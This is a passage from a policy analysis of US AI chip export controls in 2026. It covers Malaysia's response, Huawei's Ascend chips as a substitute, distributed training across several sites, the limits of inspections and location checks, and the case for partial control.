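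The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The rule mostly burdens those other investors, because American companies are largely exempt from the five-country requirement. Anwar's position cannot exempt a Chinese-owned or Malaysian data centre from US law, because Washington can stop the chips before they leave Taiwan. But it could determine whether Malaysian officials help enforce that law once the chips have arrived, and so whether Washington finds that Malaysia tolerates evasion.

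### The first weeks

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Investors in Malaysia reacted before the rule took effect. Several data centre stocks dropped sharply on 17 November, with MN Holdings falling by as much as 19 per cent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

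Suppliers then seem to have gone further than the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a South Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that even servers already ordered will not arrive. BIS had given shipments already in transit until 21 December to arrive, and other sellers could apply for licences. But a company that has just seen competitors' employees face smuggling charges may prefer to send nothing until it knows how BIS will decide, which would delay legitimate buyers, such as Malaysian universities, as well as smugglers' front companies.

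The same article reports that banks have paused loans for related projects and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A sale within one of the five countries now needs a licence too, unless the buyer is American. Desperate sellers might be tempted to ignore this requirement, and the rule would then temporarily add to the supply of chips for smugglers.

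SemiAnalysis puts the value of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the licence rule at $12.58 billion (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). This early count comes from a company that sells supply-chain data, and it combines projects that may never happen with others that need only a licence. It still suggests that the licence rule affected the market within about two weeks, whereas the diffusion rule's caps never took effect.

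SemiAnalysis also thinks that Chinese developers may move their training to China and keep running finished models abroad. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so a Chinese company could serve foreign customers from many small, unlinked sites, each below the threshold of 758 H100-equivalents. Training a frontier model that way would be much harder.

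## Late 2026: how far control of chips still reaches potential havens

In the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department threatened to restrict chip supply to countries that tolerate evasion. The threat has force only if those countries still need new chips and cannot get enough from non-American companies, and if US officials notice when someone breaks the rules.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

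Huawei is the most likely alternative supplier. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the end of the uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated about 4 per cent for 2026, on the generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million chips. It expected the figure to fall to 2 per cent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production.

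The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 are a version it designed for running finished models, which has slower memory. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

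The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip, has a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of an H100. To match the basic allocation that the diffusion rule gave each middle-tier country, a refused country would need:

790 million TPP ÷ 8,000 ≈ 99,000 chips

About 100,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips would cost about $2 billion at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes. A Gulf state could afford that, but it would have to persuade Huawei to sell it nearly a third of the 950DTs the company is expected to make in 2026, while Chinese developers are short of chips. Matching the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia would take about two-thirds of Huawei's entire output for the year.

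The buyer would also have to get the cluster to work. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in one system. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in this area, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well such large systems perform.

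Huawei has exported few Ascend chips, if any. In August 2026 it bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government using 2,008 Ascend chips, 1,408 of them for training. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reports that this would be the first confirmed export of the chips, which Huawei had been trying to sell abroad for more than a year. If the training chips were all 950DTs and sustained 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would need more than two years to repeat the training of GPT-4, which a full 2025 allocation of H100s could do in 12 days.

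The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Egypt then announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). If the full $1 billion bought Nvidia B300s at about $40,000 each, Egypt would get 25,000 chips, or about 85,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei had offered about 1,000. Its bid therefore seems to have been more useful to Egypt as a bargaining tool than as a source of computing power. A government that Washington had refused for weak oversight could also use a Huawei offer as leverage, and US officials would then have to choose between enforcing their conditions and keeping Huawei out.

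Malaysia may go further. In September, Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the country was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million state project. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported that the chip under consideration was the older Ascend 910C and that Malaysia had not announced a decision. Even if Malaysia spent all the money on chips at $20,000 each, it would get fewer than 20,000 H100-equivalents, about two-fifths of its old allocation. In June, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Huawei was also considering that region. Brazilian buyers may have become more interested since November, when they began to need US licences.

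Foreign customers can also rent Ascend chips without importing any. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to them on 30 November, and says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days (TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026)). One cluster for foreign customers, in a coastal city in southern China, cost about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At $20,000 per chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips. In 40 days, those chips could perform about a quarter of the operations used to train GPT-4. Renting the chips would not turn the customer's country into a compute haven, because they stay in China and the Chinese government decides how to supervise them.

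In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This is still far below what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That comparison is the right one for a contest between the United States and China, but for compute havens, the number of chips a single country can get matters. One per cent of 12 million is 120,000, more than twice the 2025 allocation, so a country refused US chips could find a serious alternative long before Huawei catches up with Nvidia.

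### Chips already in place

Refusing to sell a country more chips does not switch off the ones it has. The Nusajaya campus held an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, a month before Malaysian buyers began to need licences. Suppose that Washington stopped all deliveries and that 5 per cent of the chips broke down each year without being replaced:

584,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 501,000

After three years the campus would still have ten times Malaysia's basic allocation. If 10 per cent of its chips broke down each year, it would have more than eight times that allocation.

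A cut-off therefore threatens a country's plans more than its existing capacity. Malaysia had 117 approved data centre projects when BIS released the new rule, and within two days its trade minister was telling the industry to comply. A country that had finished building would have less reason to hurry. For the same reason, conditions cover more chips if they are imposed early. Nusajaya had about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, just before BIS published the diffusion rule. Conditions imposed then would have applied to nearly everything its owners have installed since.

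The supplier regains some influence partly because countries need its newer chips to compete commercially. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell. With the same electricity supply, a country that could not upgrade would get less than a fifth of the computing power of one that could. Its data centres would lose commercial customers to newer ones elsewhere, though they could still train anything they could train before.

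Data centres also need spare parts, including replacement processors, circuit boards and network equipment. An operator that cannot buy them can take parts from some of its machines to repair others, so a shortage shrinks a cluster gradually. An operator cut off from Nvidia's software updates could likewise keep using the version it had, but would miss security fixes and improvements for new kinds of models. To use this dependence as a sanction, Washington would have to restrict support for chips that a country had bought lawfully, which would give other buyers a reason to distrust American hardware.

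Ownership gives the US its most direct influence over installed chips. US officials can order an American company to disconnect a customer in Johor immediately, whereas a Malaysian operator might refuse. By exempting American buyers from the five-country requirement, BIS has favoured the owners it can most easily compel later, though a host government could still seize their data centres.

### The 2025 allocation at the scale of 2026

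Leading developers rarely publish how many operations they use to train a model, so hardware is a more reliable basis for comparison. The basic allocation of 49,900 H100-equivalents, meant to last three years, is about 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. If all of the roughly 120 capped countries had used their full allocations, they would have taken about a quarter of that year's output.

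The allocation is also less than a tenth of the estimated capacity at Nusajaya, and the biggest American sites may be larger still. In 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, the two could perform:

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic country allocation | 49,900 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Nusajaya campus, October 2026 | 584,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

A country held to the cap would therefore have fallen well behind. But better training methods would have let it do more with the same chips each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A developer using the full allocation for 90 days in early 2027 could then match a model that would have taken four times as many operations in early 2025:

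1.5 × 10²⁶ × 2² = 6 × 10²⁶

To keep the country at the same level of ability, BIS would have had to cut the cap to about 12,500 H100-equivalents by then. But a cap on new deliveries only slows further growth. Keeping the chips already in the country from becoming more useful would have required removing them or restricting their use.

### One model, several sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections and usually a single site. Researchers have been developing methods that need much less communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a while. The groups then exchange summaries of what changed, combine them and continue from the result.

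*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over ordinary internet connections. The run trained a model with 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Each participant contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and could join or leave during the run. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed what they sent by a factor of more than 146. At four bytes per parameter, an uncompressed update would be about 288 gigabytes, so the compressed one is about 2 gigabytes, which a good internet connection can handle.

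Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in conventional clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
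| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | Single cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Single cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

This is good evidence that distance no longer rules out training a fairly large model. It is weaker evidence that distance costs nothing, because the developers used different data and methods, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The run was also small by the standards of 2026. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, which gives:

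6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4 and a two-hundredth of the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶.

*Agora* (2026) describes conventional training as based on fast connections in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that belongs to one operator. A run across several sites may lack some of these. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers with different hardware. Communication added only 6 per cent to the running time when the sites exchanged results every 1,000 steps. But after 20,000 steps the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. The paper concludes that the benefit for now is "operational rather than competitive", since the method lets researchers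 combine scattered computing time into one run.

Large developers have their own reasons to loosen the links between chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million will have a failure about every 13 seconds, and in conventional training a single failure can stop everything. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a system in which groups of chips report to a central coordinator that does not wait for slow or broken ones. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, sixteen loosely linked groups spent 86 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 per cent for a single group that could keep running without its failed chips. Models trained with the system performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The team used only thousands of real chips and aimed to cope with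 breakdowns, so the results do not show how well such a system would train a frontier model across several countries. They do suggest that the companies best able to develop these methods will keep improving them regardless of export controls.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs from their physical size. But it notes that nobody yet knows how far distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

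### Limits that miss the total

The paper compares splitting a training run between cloud providers to splitting bank deposits to keep each one below the reporting threshold. National limits have the same weakness, even when nobody is trying to avoid them, because each government could enforce its own limit perfectly without anyone checking the total. A developer with 40,000 H100-equivalents in each of four countries would be within the 2025 allocation in every country, yet would have 160,000 in total, more than three times the allocation for one country.

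The 2025 rule barred only validated operators from training the largest closed models "in whole or in part" outside the top tier. The 2026 rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, but only when they supply companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Sites that exchange only occasional compressed updates might not count as "linked" under the rule, though BIS could clarify the definition after the comment period ends in January 2027.

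A limit on each developer's total compute, wherever the chips are, would address the problem better. To enforce it, an authority would need operators in many countries to report their large customers, and neither rule set up such a system for developers in general.

### Inspectors and location checks

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 for all its work, from licensing to criminal investigations, and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. One of them covered Southeast Asia and Australia from Singapore. BIS's resources may have grown since then, but its task has grown much faster. An officer inspecting one of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects each week would need more than two years to inspect them all. Nanos and colleagues estimate suspicious server trade in 2026 at about $11 billion, nearly 60 times BIS's 2024 budget.

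The new licence requirements add to this workload. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not shown how much diversion the extra licences would stop, compared with better enforcement of the controls it already had. Officials get information from licensing before a shipment leaves, but they can't use it to confirm where the chips are a year later.

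The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to fill that gap. It would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether they had been diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. Signals are the strictest option and could use the response-time method that BIS suggested to national operators in 2025.

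In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A supporter's recollection of private talks is limited evidence, but the tracking method relies on ordinary network timing, so the harder problems are probably tampering and cost.

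The bill leaves a lot to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Under that version, the department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, longer than in the original bill, and could choose inspections instead of location signals. The text calls for "periodic" inspections, and Rehman objects that an operator who knows the date can bring back missing items or remove forbidden ones in time. Unannounced visits would fix this, but a foreign government would have to allow them.

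The requirement would apply to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. On a natural reading, it would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already running in Malaysia unless they moved or changed hands. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027.

The bill's chances of becoming law have improved. It is one of three chip-security bills that members of Congress are negotiating over and could add to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico.

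A location check would strengthen chip security, especially in a country where BIS has almost no staff. It would do nothing for AI safety, because a chip in Johor would pass the check as long as it stayed there, whatever model its user trained on it.

### The case for partial control

Defenders of export controls can accept most of these gaps and still argue that the controls are worth having. Even when some buyers get around them, the controls make large clusters slower and more expensive to build.

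The prices support them, at least for training. On Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, before counting Huawei's weaker software. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so the gap disappears for work limited by memory speed, including much of the work of running finished models. A country refused US chips would therefore face a large extra cost to train a large model and a much smaller one to run a model that someone else had trained.

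Delay also has value if someone uses the time. BIS made this argument for the diffusion rule, expecting researchers to develop safeguards in the meantime. A government could use the time to hire inspectors or write a law on dangerous models. Export controls do not make researchers or governments do this work, and they delay universities and companies with harmless projects.

The delay is greatest for the largest training runs, because they need the most chips in one place, and can be negligible for smaller ones. The 758 H100s that a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence could, in about 18 days, perform as many operations as the Covenant-72B training run used.
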